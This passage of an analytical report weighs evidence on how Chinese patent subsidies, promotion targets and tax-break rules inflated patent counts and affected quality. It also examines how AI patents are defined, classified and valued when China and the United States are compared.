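These percentages are less certain than the comparison between provinces. Cao and colleagues calculated them by removing the subsidies from their model, not by observing similar firms with and without subsidies in these years, so the percentages depend on whether real firms make the trade-off that the model assumes. The model also includes only a limited number of possible causes of the growth. For example, it leaves out professors who file patents to win promotion. Its useful result is the mechanism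 by which a subsidy could increase patents and slow technical progress at the same time.

### How many filings the year-end rush adds

The year-end rush gives a rough idea of how much last-minute filing contributes to the annual count. In the average city studied by Chen and colleagues, applicants filed 21.8 percent of a year's applications in November and December, and an average of 7.8 percent in each of the other ten months. At that pace, they would have filed 15.6 percent in the last two months, so the excess is about 6 percent of the year's filings.

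The true number of extra filings at year-end is probably lower. Holidays around the Chinese New Year and in early October reduce filings in those months, which makes November and December look busier by comparison. Some of the rush is also ordinary deadline behavior, as seen in South Korea. The surge is good evidence that officials influence filing, but it cannot measure all of their influence because it leaves out filings they push for at other times of the year, such as March.

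In a 2021 *Nature Biotechnology* article, which China IPR summarizes, Zhen Sun and colleagues blamed the national growth target for the year-end rush to file, because the rush and the citation gap between year-end patents and others both grew after 2001. Chen and colleagues also found lower citations for year-end patents, but they object that a before-and-after comparison can show only that the target made the rush worse, not that the target created it.

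Their own regressions give some support to each side. Among cities whose filings had grown by less than 20 percent by September, growth that was 10 percentage points slower went with a year-end share about 0.6 points higher. Among faster-growing cities, a city's own growth made no measurable difference. Officials who feared missing a target and relaxed once they were safely past it would produce this pattern. But if the targets were responsible, the effect of slow growth should have been stronger after 2005, when most provinces had adopted them, and it was not.

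A city's rank within its province mattered most among cities with fast growth. With growth held constant, the year-end share in these cities was 2.3 percentage points higher in the lowest-ranked fifth than in the highest-ranked fifth. Among cities with slow growth, the difference was 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues' argument that rivalry between officials is the underlying cause therefore rests mainly on cities that had little reason to worry about missing a target. Because they calculated rank from growth, the effects of rank and growth are hard to separate among cities that were behind on both. Rivalry looks like the better explanation for why the year-end rush exists, and targets may well have added to it.

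### Officials who count patents but cannot judge them

China's high-tech certification program, known to economists as InnoCom, offers a sharper test because its reward stops at a fixed number of patents. For *Losses from Trade*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022) obtained the scores that officials in one large city gave applicants. A firm needed 70 points out of 100 to get the lower tax rate. Intellectual property was worth up to 30 points, and research management, record of commercializing technology and growth prospects made up the other 70. A firm with no points for intellectual property therefore needed full marks on everything else.

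Since 2008, officials had scored firms' intellectual property by counting it. A firm could get the top grade with one invention patent or six utility models, designs or software copyrights, and having more didn't raise its score. The patents had to be less than three years old, but the firm could have bought them.

Wei and colleagues found that a firm's score rose with the number of its patents, but not with the citations those patents later received or the rate at which owners renewed them. Officials also gave bought patents as much credit as patents from a firm's own laboratory. They may have relied on counts because citations and renewals come years after the decision, and a local official cannot easily judge a patent on, say, signal processing.

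Firms increased their patenting most where the tax break rewarded it. After 2008, firms that competed for the tax break acquired more patents than their earlier trend would predict, and the increase was greatest among those that had started with fewer than six. The quality of those firms' patents also fell the most. A general improvement in Chinese technology would not explain this pattern well, because it should also have benefited firms that already had six patents. Nor would the greater room for growth among firms with few patents explain, on its own, why the quality of their patents fell so much.

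The program also affected organizations that could not apply for it. Yearly patent sales rose by 18 percent after the 2008 change, and a growing share went from ineligible sellers to firms seeking certification. The quality of these patents fell especially sharply. A company outside the favored industries could produce a cheap patent and sell it to a company that needed a sixth for certification. If ineligible firms also file more in order to sell to eligible ones, comparing the two groups underestimates the subsidy's effect.

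Wei and colleagues estimate that the program cost society about 2 billion yuan a year in this one city, or 59 percent of the money spent on it. That figure comes from an economic model and is much less certain than the findings about scores. An earlier version of the study, *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies*, used a different measure and estimated a loss of 0.53 billion yuan a year in the revenue that patents create.

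The eight favored industries include computer and communications equipment, computer services and software, which probably contain many of the companies that file AI patents. But they also include pharmaceuticals and environmental protection, and Wei and colleagues do not report results for AI.

### The evidence that subsidies helped

Lin and colleagues draw a much more favorable conclusion from provincial data for 1995 to 2010. They linked the Chinese patent office's records to Google Patents, which lists citations and claims that the office's database lacked. Holding research spending and foreign investment constant, they found that subsidies increased a province's applications and grants, as well as its total forward citations, claims and inventors. They interpret the last three as signs of better technology.

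The effect built up over time. For applications, it was 59 percent as large in a program's first year as in its eleventh, and it leveled off around the seventh. A subsidy raised the level of filings and then stopped adding to their growth, which is why Lin and colleagues describe the effect as fading. Similarly, in Dang and Motohashi's simulation, the gap between filings with and without subsidies was stable after 2006.

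Their evidence on quality is inconclusive because it uses provincial totals. Suppose a subsidy raises a province's patents from 100 to 150 and the citations to them from 200 to 240. Citations per patent fall from 2 to 1.6, but the regression records an increase in citations. More patents nearly always bring more total citations, claims and inventors, so these results are compatible with better patents, worse patents or no change in quality.

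Lin and colleagues point out that the average patent improved over the period. Claims per patent rose from 4.2 in 1993 to 6.2 in 2010, and average citations also rose. But some of this improvement came before the first subsidy. Citations also tend to rise when filings grow quickly, because there are more later patents to cite the earlier ones.

Lin and colleagues use two measures that avoid the problem with totals, the share of applications that applicants withdrew and the share of granted patents still in force five years after application. Subsidies had no significant effect on either. If subsidies had mainly produced worthless patents, one would expect owners to abandon more of them, so these results count in favor of Lin and colleagues. But the renewal test is lenient. A Chinese patent took almost four years to be granted, so the owner of a typical patent had to keep it for only about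 a year to pass, and the fee at that stage was only 1,200 yuan a year.

They also found that the growth came largely from experienced applicants, who filed 3.5 times as many applications as newcomers in the first year of a program and 5.3 times as many after ten years. The subsidies evidently did more than attract amateurs with nothing to patent. However, experienced applicants also know best how to split one idea into several applications.

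### Whether the design of the subsidy explains the disagreement

Lin and colleagues record only whether a province had a subsidy program, so their estimate averages over very different programs. Zhejiang, Shandong and several other provinces refunded fees only after the patent office granted the patent, while others paid as soon as an applicant filed. Dang and Motohashi separated these two kinds of payment and found that they moved the grant rate in opposite directions. The average effect could therefore look harmless even if some programs did real damage.

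The two teams also disagree about how generous the programs were. Lin and colleagues describe them as partial refunds from which nobody could make a profit, while Dang and Motohashi list some rewards for granted patents that exceeded the cost of a patent. A program that only refunds fees gives some protection against worthless filings because the applicant still has to pay for an attorney, but a reward larger than the total cost removes that protection.

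In Dang and Motohashi's data, examination subsidies made applications from private firms more likely to be granted and those from state-owned and foreign-funded firms less likely. This is probably because private firms used the money to continue with applications they could not otherwise afford, while the others used it to pursue weaker ones. *Shaping Innovation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds that the effect of industrial policies on patents varies with the type of policy and the country's income level, so results from China may not carry over to a richer country with different incentives.

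In 2021, China ended payments at the filing stage nationwide and limited further support to granted invention patents. *Plural pathways of adaptation* (Labarbe, 2026) examines about 1.8 million patents from 1,256 listed Chinese companies before and after the change. Overall growth slowed by only a third of a percentage point. But growth in invention patents sped up by 4.3 points, while growth in utility models slowed by 7.6 points and turned into a decline. Companies seem to have moved toward the kind of patent that still earned support. There is no unaffected group of companies to compare them with, so other events of those years could be partly responsible.

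Differences in subsidy design probably explain some of the disagreement, since a single on-or-off variable hides differences that matter. How each team measured quality explains at least as much. A province's total citations can rise while individual patents become narrower, so Lin and colleagues' results and Dang and Motohashi's can both be correct. The evidence that subsidies increased filings is strong, and neither team disputes it, but the evidence that they improved the average patent is weak.

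### Which patents the estimates cover

Labarbe found that the gap between invention patents and utility models was about four times as wide in the smallest quarter of listed companies as in the largest, which suggests that small companies had depended more on filing subsidies. Dang and Motohashi's 30 percent estimate covers only large and medium-sized industrial firms, so the figure for all Chinese applicants would be higher if small firms responded more strongly. The estimate also excludes universities, whose staff could earn promotions as well as cash for patents.

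The 30 percent estimate is also old. Dang and Motohashi's data end in 2008 and Lin and colleagues' in 2010, and Cao and colleagues fitted their model to firms in 2011–2013. Chen and colleagues' data run to 2019 but concern only the timing of applications. By the AI Index's count, yearly grants of AI patents worldwide grew more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2024, so almost all AI patents are more recent than the filings behind the estimate. None of these studies estimates the effect on AI patents separately, and the figure for Chinese manufacturers in 2008 could be too high or too low for AI developers today.

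## What patent quality means and how it is measured

Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Chinese patents from Dang and Motohashi, partly because "quality" has several meanings. One is legal validity, or whether a patent would survive a challenge, which depends on whether the invention was new and inventive when the applicant filed. Another is technical importance, or how much later technology builds on the invention. A third is private value, or what the patent brings its owner through protected sales, license fees or government rewards.

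A patent can have one of these without the others. The narrow lamp patent, which requires a brass base and a tilted sensor, is probably valid because nobody had made that exact lamp before. Nobody will build on it, and competitors can easily avoid it, but it could be worth hundreds of thousands of yuan a year to a firm that needs one more patent to qualify for the high-tech tax rate. An important invention can also have an invalid patent. If an engineer describes a new kind of sensor at a public conference and applies for a patent two years later, the patent is invalid because the talk had already made the idea public, even if every lamp maker adopts the sensor.

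Analysts comparing countries' AI capability mostly want to know how technically important the patents are. They often use validity and private value as proxies, because these are easier to observe through the recorded decisions of examiners and owners.

### Grants and claims

The grant rate is the share of applications that end in a patent. It depends on examiners' opinions about validity and on how many applicants ask for an examination. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Creating the China Patent Dataset* that many applicants in China never do. Suppose applicants file 100 applications, pay for 60 examinations and receive 45 patents. The grant rate is 45 percent of all applications but 75 percent of examined ones. If a subsidy for the examination fee then leads to 90 examinations and 60 patents, the rate for all applications rises to 60 percent, while the rate for examined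 ones falls to 67 percent.

*The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) found that between 40 and 60 percent of Chinese invention applications ended in a patent in most years and fields. The rate fell from 2000 to 2015, while examiners' rejections rose from under 5 percent of applications to about 20 percent. Applications may have become worse, or examiners stricter. The law also changed in 2009, when China began to require full worldwide novelty, according to *China's Patent Explosion and Its Quality Implications* (Long and Wang, 2014). The grant rate is almost useless for measuring the quality of utility models, because the patent office approved nearly 99 percent of the domestic applications in Long and Wang's data.

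Courts and patent offices can also annul a patent after a challenge, which tests validity more directly. In Long and Wang's data, this happened to only about 3 in 10,000 domestic invention applications. The low rate doesn't show that the rest were valid, because few people would pay to challenge a patent that doesn't restrict them.

Claim breadth, or how much a patent's claims cover, affects both the patent's validity and its private value. Researchers often approximate it by the length of the claims, since narrower claims tend to be longer, or by the number of independent claims, which stand alone instead of adding detail to another claim. Applicants can inflate a claim count by dividing one claim into several. Boeing and colleagues found that the average Chinese claim became 50 to 100 percent longer between 1990 and 2019, depending on the field, and that the number of independent claims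 per application has fallen since the early 2000s. Rewards for granted patents encourage both trends. But claims were already getting longer before Shanghai introduced the first subsidy, and applicants have to draft around more earlier patents as a field becomes crowded.

### Citations

Forward citations are the most common measure of technical importance. A patent receives a forward citation when a later applicant or examiner lists it as relevant to a new application. Chinese patents receive most of their citations over the six years after they are filed, so recent patents look less influential than they will turn out to be. Boeing and colleagues attribute most of the fall in average citations after 2010 to this delay.

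Subsidies can inflate citations as well as filings. If each new application cites two earlier Chinese patents, a subsidy that raises filings from 100 to 200 also raises citations from 200 to 400. The earlier patents then look twice as influential, although no one has learned anything more from them. Companies can also inflate citations by citing their own patents.

The economist Philipp Boeing argues that only foreign citations are a valid measure of Chinese patent quality. Boeing (2020), in *Innovative China*, describes research with Elisabeth Mueller on PCT applications, whose international search reports list relevant earlier patents in a way that is comparable across countries. Chinese applications from 2001 to 2009 reached 32.1 percent of a benchmark based mainly on high-income countries when measured by foreign citations. China came close to the benchmark or passed it when the two researchers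 included domestic citations and self-citations. In Germany, which did not subsidize patents, all three kinds of citation worked as indicators of quality. Policy is therefore a plausible cause of the discrepancy in China, although fast growth in filings for any other reason would also increase domestic citations.

A score below 100 percent does not by itself indicate padding. The United States scored 123.3 percent, South Korea 93.5, Germany 71.9 and Japan 59.6. Foreign inventors and examiners may cite some countries' patents less because of differences in language or industry. Those differences less easily explain why China's score is only a little over half of Japan's.

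Chinese citations are hard to count. Later Chinese patents tend to cite the first publication of an application instead of the granted patent, so researchers who count only citations to granted patents will miss many. Lerner and colleagues also found an application from the Naval University of Engineering that had led to two granted documents with the same date and content.

China looks better when patent quality is measured by closeness to science. *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier*, from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, reports this result from a July 2026 working paper in which Josh Lerner and colleagues compared Chinese and American patents. Lerner told Fortune (2026) that universities were more prominent in these technologies than in the rest of the Chinese patent system. That may explain part of the result, because academics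 tend to patent things close to published research. Closeness to science doesn't show that anyone uses the inventions.

### Renewals, protection abroad and share prices

An owner who keeps paying renewal fees presumably thinks the patent is worth at least the fees, so how long a patent is renewed is a measure of its value to the owner. Long and Wang found that, among domestic patents that had ended by 2010, invention patents had lasted 83 months on average, utility models 49 and designs 43. These averages understate how long patents last in general because they exclude those still in force.

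Governments can inflate this measure by rewarding ownership, as the high-tech tax program in *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies* did. It can then make sense to renew a useless patent, even for an owner who only hopes to sell it to a firm that wants the tax break. Long and Wang found some evidence of this. While a province had a policy that rewarded patents, owners of invention patents and utility models were 8 to 9 percent less likely to let them lapse in a given year, other things equal. Owners of design patents, however, were more likely to let them lapse.

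Protection abroad is another sign of private value, because each foreign patent costs money. A PCT application is weaker evidence, since it gives only a temporary pending status, as CSIS's *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?* explains. PCT applications may also be a target for gaming, and Boeing notes that China has sought to lead the world in them. In most fields, Boeing and colleagues could link fewer than 1 percent of Chinese invention applications to a related US filing, though in electricity the share rose from about 0.3 percent in 2000 to 3 percent in 2012. Low shares do not necessarily mean weak inventions, because a Chinese company can grow large without leaving its home market, whereas a Dutch company soon needs protection in Germany.

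For listed companies, researchers can estimate private value from share prices, using a method that Leonid Kogan and colleagues developed for US patents. They compare the company's share return in the days around a grant with the return of the whole market. Most of the difference has nothing to do with the patent, so a statistical model estimates the small part that does. The value of each patent is then

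value = estimated return due to the patents × company's market value ÷ [number of patents granted that day × (1 − p)]

where p is the chance of a grant that investors had already expected. Suppose a company worth 10 billion yuan receives one patent and the model attributes a return of 0.02 percent to it, or 2 million yuan. If investors had expected a grant with a probability of 60 percent, the share price already included 60 percent of the patent's value. The 2 million yuan is the remaining 40 percent, so the whole patent is worth 5 million yuan.

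*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) applies this method to listed Chinese firms. Kogan and colleagues assume that no patent has a negative value, so their model gives every patent a positive estimate, even if investors ignored it. Investors may also value a patent for the tax break it helps to secure. A patent that exists only to earn a subsidy can therefore still get a positive estimate from share prices.

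### Scoring patents by their text

Boeing and colleagues measure technical importance from the content of patents. They used all of the about 11.3 million invention patent applications filed in China from 1985 to 2019. A language model from the Canadian company Cohere turned each abstract into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and cosine similarity, which is at most 1, measures how close two embeddings are. For example, "electric vehicle" has a similarity of 0.93 to "automobile" and 0.90 to "horse carriage". That gap is large because the similarities between pairs of patent abstracts have a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

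A simple way to score a patent is to subtract its similarity to earlier patents from its similarity to later ones. A patent scores well if it differed from what came before and resembled what came after. But an unimportant patent can score well just because it resembles an important one from the same year.

To avoid this, Boeing and colleagues score all the patents of a field and year together. They divide patents into about 75,000 narrow technology classes. For each class and year, they calculate the average embedding over that year and the two before it, and the average over the next three years. Their model, slightly simplified, is

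later average = ρ × earlier average + sum of (importance × embedding) + other influences

The sum covers all patents filed in the class that year. The number ρ measures how much of the earlier average carries over, and the other influences include ten related classes and US patents in the same class. The importance scores are the weights that best reproduce the movement from the earlier average to the later one. For example, if a class is split evenly between lead-acid and lithium battery patents, and the next three years of filings move toward lithium, the lithium patents get positive scores and the lead-acid patents negative ones. If ten of the lithium patents are nearly identical, the method divides the credit among them.

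Any movement is toward about half of the patents and away from the other half, so the average score of all patents is close to zero every year, regardless of their quality. Boeing and colleagues report a fall in average importance, which they calculate only from patents with positive scores.

The importance scores agree with other evidence. Patents at the 90th percentile of importance received 0.11 more citations than those at the 10th, while the overall average was 0.44. Among industrial firms from 1998 to 2007, each additional patent in the top 2 percent by importance was associated with about 0.40 percent higher productivity, compared with 0.14 percent for each patent in the top 2 percent by citations. The link between importance and productivity was weaker when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time.

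The average for a patent class shifts toward whatever applicants file. If a subsidy leads thousands of applicants to file on a fashionable topic, the early patents on that topic will look important even if the technology never works. A government can therefore game the score more easily than a single applicant can.

### A falling average and a rising total

Average importance among the positively scored patents fell over the period. Boeing and colleagues give two reasons. New patents increasingly resembled those of the preceding years, so there was less movement to explain. Classes also became more crowded. In a summary of the study, they explain that the average patent had about 100 others in its class and year in 2005 and about 700 in 2019, so each tended to account for less of the movement.

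The number of breakthrough patents, which Boeing and colleagues define as those with scores in the top 1, 5 or 10 percent across all years, kept growing, but more slowly. It grew by 15 to 20 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and by roughly 4 to 7 percent a year at the end of the period.

More breakthroughs and a lower average are compatible if ordinary patents grow faster still. In this made-up example, a breakthrough is worth 10 points and any other patent 1 point:

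| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs | 10 | 15 |
| Other patents | 90 | 285 |
| All patents | 100 | 300 |
| Total points | 190 | 435 |
| Average points per patent | 1.9 | 1.45 |

The average falls by 24 percent even though the number of breakthroughs rises by half and the total more than doubles. The total or the number of breakthroughs is a better guide to a country's capability than the average, but the average is useful for correcting a count. An analyst who assumed that the later patents were as good as the earlier ones would expect 570 points from 300 patents, 31 percent more than the actual total.

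Some of the slowdown in breakthroughs may come from the scoring method. Since patents in a crowded class share the credit, an invention as good as one from 2005 would probably score lower in 2019, while the threshold for a breakthrough stays the same. The recent trend in the average is also uncertain. Boeing and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, from February 2024, that average importance fell from 2000 to 2010 but had risen since.

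The decline varied across technologies. In the group of physics classes that includes computing, about 28 percent of the patents from 2000–2010 were in classes that changed faster in the following decade than before, compared with 2 percent in mining.

Patents from state-owned firms scored above those from private firms in almost every year, and by 2005 they scored highest of all. In slides from August 2025, with another year of data, Boeing and colleagues show that this advantage had disappeared by 2013. Overseas applicants scored lower than Chinese firms from 2000 onward, although most came from countries such as Japan, the United States and Germany and were probably not technically behind, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better technology. Boeing and colleagues suggest that many overseas applicants filed in China to protect exports, without influencing what Chinese inventors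 did next. State firms may have scored well partly because government plans steered everyone toward the topics these firms already worked on. Boeing's 2020 review cites evidence that patenting by state-owned firms was associated with productivity gains until 2006 but not afterward.

### How much of the decline subsidies caused

Boeing and colleagues did not test whether subsidies caused the decline, and their summary describes the reasons as "less clear". American patents have also become more crowded and more similar to earlier ones since 1976, without Chinese-style filing subsidies. By 2010, Chinese patenting was changing at about the pace that American patenting had reached in the mid-1990s. Some of the decline would therefore probably have happened without subsidies, though they may well have sped it up.

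*Does China Really Dominate Global Innovation?* (Putnam, Luu and Ngo, 2021) estimates a much larger effect. It compares China with other knowledge-based economies to predict how many patent applications China should have had. According to ITIF, the prediction for 2018 was about 212,200 applications from Chinese residents, while the actual number was 1.4 million. ITIF's summary also puts the quality of the patents in this surge at 19 percent of what it would have been without subsidies, a fall of 81 percent.

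If subsidies caused the whole gap, they raised filings by about 560 percent, compared with 30 percent in Dang and Motohashi's published estimate and 160 percent in Li's. Part of the difference could be real, since Putnam and colleagues look at a later year and at all applicants. But their gap is everything the economic indicators don't explain, including changes in patent law, pressure from foreign competitors and the promotion of officials, as well as subsidies. The quality figure of 19 percent probably has the same weakness. Predicted filings are 15 percent of actual filings, which is so close to 19 percent that the quality estimate may largely restate the gap in quantity. These figures are better read as a sign that Chinese filing behavior was unusual than as a measurement of what subsidies did.

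Long and Wang tested the effect of policies more directly. They identified nine provinces that had passed laws or regulations offering money or tax breaks for patents by 2011, and used 4.3 million domestic applications from 1985 to 2010 to compare them with the other provinces. Applications rose by 1.7 per 10,000 residents after a policy began. Among patents that had already ended, the share that owners had kept for more than three years fell by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of about 41 percent. Companies also withdrew slightly more of their applications, but other applicants did not.

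Long and Wang followed individual patents over time and found that owners were about 1.5 times as likely to drop a patent in a given year if they had applied for it after a policy began. For invention patents alone, the figure was 1.3. The comparison controls for whether a policy was still in force, which separates the quality of the patents from the extra reason to renew that an active policy gives owners. Renewals also improved slightly the longer a policy had existed, which could mean that firms had learned to do better research.

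These results suggest that promotion policies attracted patents with less private value, but they don't show how much of a national decline in technical importance the policies caused. Long and Wang acknowledge that the nine provinces may have differed from the rest in other ways. Lin and colleagues, however, concluded that subsidies improved several measures of quality. The two teams may disagree partly because they counted different things as policies. Zhejiang and Shandong are not among Long and Wang's nine provinces, yet both had programs that refunded patent fees. Long and Wang were therefore often comparing provinces that had passed a patent law with provinces that subsidized patents without passing such a law.

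## What counts as an AI patent and what AI patents are worth

The studies by Boeing, Putnam, and Long and Wang cover Chinese patents in general. Judging AI patents separately requires deciding which patents concern AI, and that decision can change the count severalfold. The AI Index counted 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Hanming Fang, Xian Gu, Hanyin Yan and Wu Zhu count 183,302 for 2023 at China's patent office alone.

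### Definitions that rarely agree

Neither the Chinese nor the US patent office has an official AI category, so researchers build their own. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four classification methods to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

| Method | What makes a patent an AI patent | Patents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Terms about neural networks, robotics or language processing | 54,000 |
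| WIPO | Keywords combined with classification codes for computing | 159,000 |
| Science citations | A reference to AI research | 178,000 |
| US patent office | A classifier trained on patent texts and citations | 595,000 |

The four sets contain 732,000 distinct patents, but only 1.37 percent of them, about 10,000, appear in all four. The keyword set is so small that this overlap could not have exceeded 7.4 percent. The share of new US patents counted as AI in 2019 ranges from 3 to 17 percent, depending on the method. The keyword and WIPO methods show growth in AI patents speeding up since the 2000s, while the other two show a recent slowdown.

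Labels also depend on the words applicants prefer. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* counts over 14,100 patent families on large language models in 2025, but only 557 on "autoregressive" models, which produce text or other output one piece at a time. Large language models are autoregressive by definition, so WIPO thinks applicants have switched to the more popular term. An applicant who expects a reward for AI patents could also add fashionable terms to an application for an ordinary control system, and a keyword search might then count it as AI.

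### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a classifier finds AI patents. Precision is the share of the patents it flags that really concern AI. Recall is the share of all real AI patents that it flags. The US patent office's original classifier, released in 2021, had a precision of 40.5 percent and a recall of 37.5 percent. Fang and his co-authors report 97.0 and 91.3 percent for theirs, a language model that they trained further on patents labeled by the office. For every 1,000 real AI patents, these rates imply:

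| | US patent office's original classifier | Fang and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents found | 375 | 913 |
| AI patents missed | 625 | 87 |
| Other patents flagged by mistake | 551 | 28 |
| Total flagged | 926 | 941 |

The official classifier misses most AI patents, and most of the patents it flags have nothing to do with AI. Yet its total is almost as accurate as the other one, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In general,

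true total = flagged total × precision ÷ recall

For the official classifier, 40.5 ÷ 37.5 is 1.08, so the true total is only 8 percent above the flagged total. An analyst who needs only the number of US AI patents could use either classifier. But anyone who used the official one to study who owns AI patents, or how often they are cited, would mostly be studying patents that aren't AI patents.

The official classifier's errors may not cancel out in another country. If it had the same recall on Chinese patents but a precision of 30 percent, it would overcount Chinese AI patents by 25 percent.

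The count also depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses, because these classifiers give each patent a probability of concerning AI. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, describe the office's newer classifier, which flags about 50 percent more documents a year than the original when both use a 50 percent cutoff. They estimate that a cutoff of about 86 percent would bring precision and recall closer to balance, making the total more accurate.

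### An easy test and a hard one

The scores of 40.5 and 97.0 percent come from different tests. For the first, examiners specializing in AI labeled 368 documents from outside the official classifier's training data, many of them unclear cases. For the second, Fang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patents that the office had collected for training. The office had found its AI examples with narrow searches for obvious cases and chosen its other examples to be far from AI in subject and citations. A classifier should do much better on such patents than on borderline ones.

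Even the easy test can produce many mistakes. Fang and colleagues use a separate classifier for each of seven subfields, such as vision and speech, and count a patent as AI if any of the seven flags it. Their published scores imply that the classifiers wrongly flagged 14 of 1,947 negative examples, or 0.7 percent. If the seven err on different patents, together they would flag about 5 percent of all patents that don't concern AI. At that rate, about 36,000 of the 183,302 Chinese patents counted as AI for 2023 would be mistakes, and about 9,000 of the 48,197 American ones. AI patents that the classifiers missed would offset some of this. The possible error is about a fifth of the count in both countries, so it affects the totals much more than the comparison between the countries.

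Human experts also struggle to label these patents. According to Pairolero and colleagues, patent examiners scored only 35 percent precision and 82 percent recall on documents from outside the training data. In another exercise, three reviewers each received 100 random documents that only the newer classifier had flagged. One reviewer judged 20 percent to be AI and another 59 percent, a gap too large to be chance. Many patents describe software that receives data, processes it and controls a device, and it is hard to say when such software counts as AI.

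The newer official classifier is a fairer comparison for Fang and colleagues' classifier than the older one. On machine learning patents held back from training, including some borderline cases, it reached 83 percent precision and 94 percent recall. Fang and colleagues' classifier reached 100 percent precision and 96 percent recall, but on an easier test. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a research brief on their study, reports only older scores for the official classifier and calls the new comparison the first reliable one. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* also finds substantial weaknesses in widely used methods and tries to improve the labels that classifiers learn from.

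Nobody has measured the precision of Fang and colleagues' classifier on labeled Chinese patents. They applied it to English versions of the abstracts and claims, and found that the patents it flagged cited American AI patents more, and had more similar vocabulary to them, than other Chinese patents did. These checks show that the classifier works to some extent in China, but it could pass them even if 40 percent of the patents it flagged were not AI patents.

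### Nearly four to one, or three, or five

Fang and colleagues find that China has granted more AI patents a year than the United States since 2020. By their count, China granted 183,302 in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197, a ratio of 3.8 to one. These totals are grants by each country's patent office, including grants to foreigners, who account for a much larger share at the US office. IFI Claims' *2023 Trends & Insights* reports that US-based organizations received a little less than half of the US patents granted that year. In China, residents filed 93.1 percent of applications in 2024, according to The Star.

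The American figure also looks too low. Fang and colleagues' data contain 227,499 US patents of all kinds for 2023. IIPLA's *China Leads Global Patent Filings in 2024* reports 319,815 US grants for 2024, 4,570 more than the year before, so the US patent office must have granted about 315,000 in 2023. More than a quarter of those seem to be missing from the data. The missing patents may also explain some of the decline in American patenting since 2020 that Fang and colleagues describe.

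The table corrects for both problems, assuming that AI patents resemble other patents in how many are missing and how many belong to foreigners.

| AI patents granted in 2023 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' count | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| With missing US patents added | 183,302 | about 66,800 | 2.7 |
| Domestic owners only, with missing US patents added | about 171,000 | about 33,000 | about 5 |

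The last row is the closest to a comparison of the two countries' inventors, though it leaves out patents that they hold abroad.

China's lead in AI patents is almost the same as its lead in patents generally. In Fang and colleagues' data, AI made up 20.5 percent of Chinese patents and 21.2 percent of American ones in 2023, compared with 3 and 15 percent in 2014. The 2023 AI count is therefore weak evidence that China is particularly strong in AI, and whatever inflates Chinese patents in general probably inflates the AI count too.

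A label that covers a fifth of all patents is also very broad. Its largest subfield is planning and control, and one example Fang and colleagues give is a patent on a controller that uses "fuzzy" rules to adjust the cooling of a computer processor. Few people asking which country leads in AI would have such a controller in mind.

### Investors value AI patents more than other patents

Fang and colleagues argue against the view that subsidies and targets have filled China's AI patent count with worthless patents. If companies filed mainly to collect subsidies, investors should pay little attention when the patents appear. Fang and colleagues use the share-price method to estimate that, in all seven subfields, Chinese AI patents are worth more on average than other Chinese patents, with the largest differences in language processing, knowledge processing and vision. American AI patents have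 a similar premium. They conclude that a "purely subsidy-driven view" is hard to reconcile with these prices, at least for listed companies.

The finding is good evidence against the claim that nearly all Chinese AI patents are worthless, but much weaker evidence against the claim that subsidies inflated the count by 30 percent, or even doubled it. Suppose listed companies hold 100 AI patents worth 10 million yuan each and 100 other patents worth 5 million each. A subsidy then adds 50 worthless patents to each group. The averages fall to 6.7 and 3.3 million yuan, so the AI patents are still worth twice as much as the others on average, although a third of them are now worthless.

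The premium on Chinese AI patents over other Chinese patents doesn't show whether subsidies and targets inflated both groups. Correcting a patent count requires knowing the value of the extra patents filed because of those policies, which can't be determined from an average. The average Chinese patent in the study has a lower estimated value than the average American one, but American companies also have higher market values, which could explain the difference.

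Company size could account for some of the premium within China. The same percentage gain in share price produces a higher estimated patent value for a larger company. If large companies own a bigger share of AI patents than of other patents, AI patents will have a higher average estimated value even if investors react to both in the same way.

Share prices also don't measure the value of patents held by universities or unlisted companies. Stanford SCCEI writes that the premium includes patents held by Chinese universities, but universities have no shares. Yet worthless patents seem most likely at universities, where filing can earn a promotion, and at small companies, which seem to have depended more on filing subsidies.

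### Whether private firms use state-sector patents

For owners without a share price, Fang and colleagues turn to citations. Private companies have little reason to build on useless patents, so their citations of patents from universities and state-owned firms should indicate technical value. Fang and colleagues calculate

citation propensity = share of citations that go to one type of owner ÷ that type's share of all patents

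and scale the results so that they add up to 1. For AI patents held by Chinese private firms, the propensity is 0.467 toward other private firms, 0.321 toward state-owned firms and 0.212 toward universities and research institutes. Fang and colleagues add the last two to get 0.533, which is more than 0.467, and conclude that private firms are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on those of other private firms.

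This conclusion doesn't follow. With three types of owner, a firm that ignored ownership would have a propensity of 0.333 toward each, so the two state-sector figures would add up to 0.667, which is more than their actual sum. A private firm is about 1.5 times as likely to cite a patent owned by another private firm as one owned by a state-owned firm, and 2.2 times as likely as one owned by a university.

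The same correction changes the comparison with the United States. Fang and colleagues describe American universities as an "ivory tower" whose patents mostly cite other academic patents, and Chinese universities do cite companies more. But American companies cite a university patent about 90 percent as often as another company's patent, while Chinese private firms cite a university patent only 45 percent as often as another private firm's. By this measure, American companies make more use of academic patents than Chinese private firms do.

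State-owned firms' patents still have some value, judging by how often private firms cite them. In AI, private firms cite a state-owned firm's patent 69 percent as often as a private firm's, compared with 57 percent in other fields.

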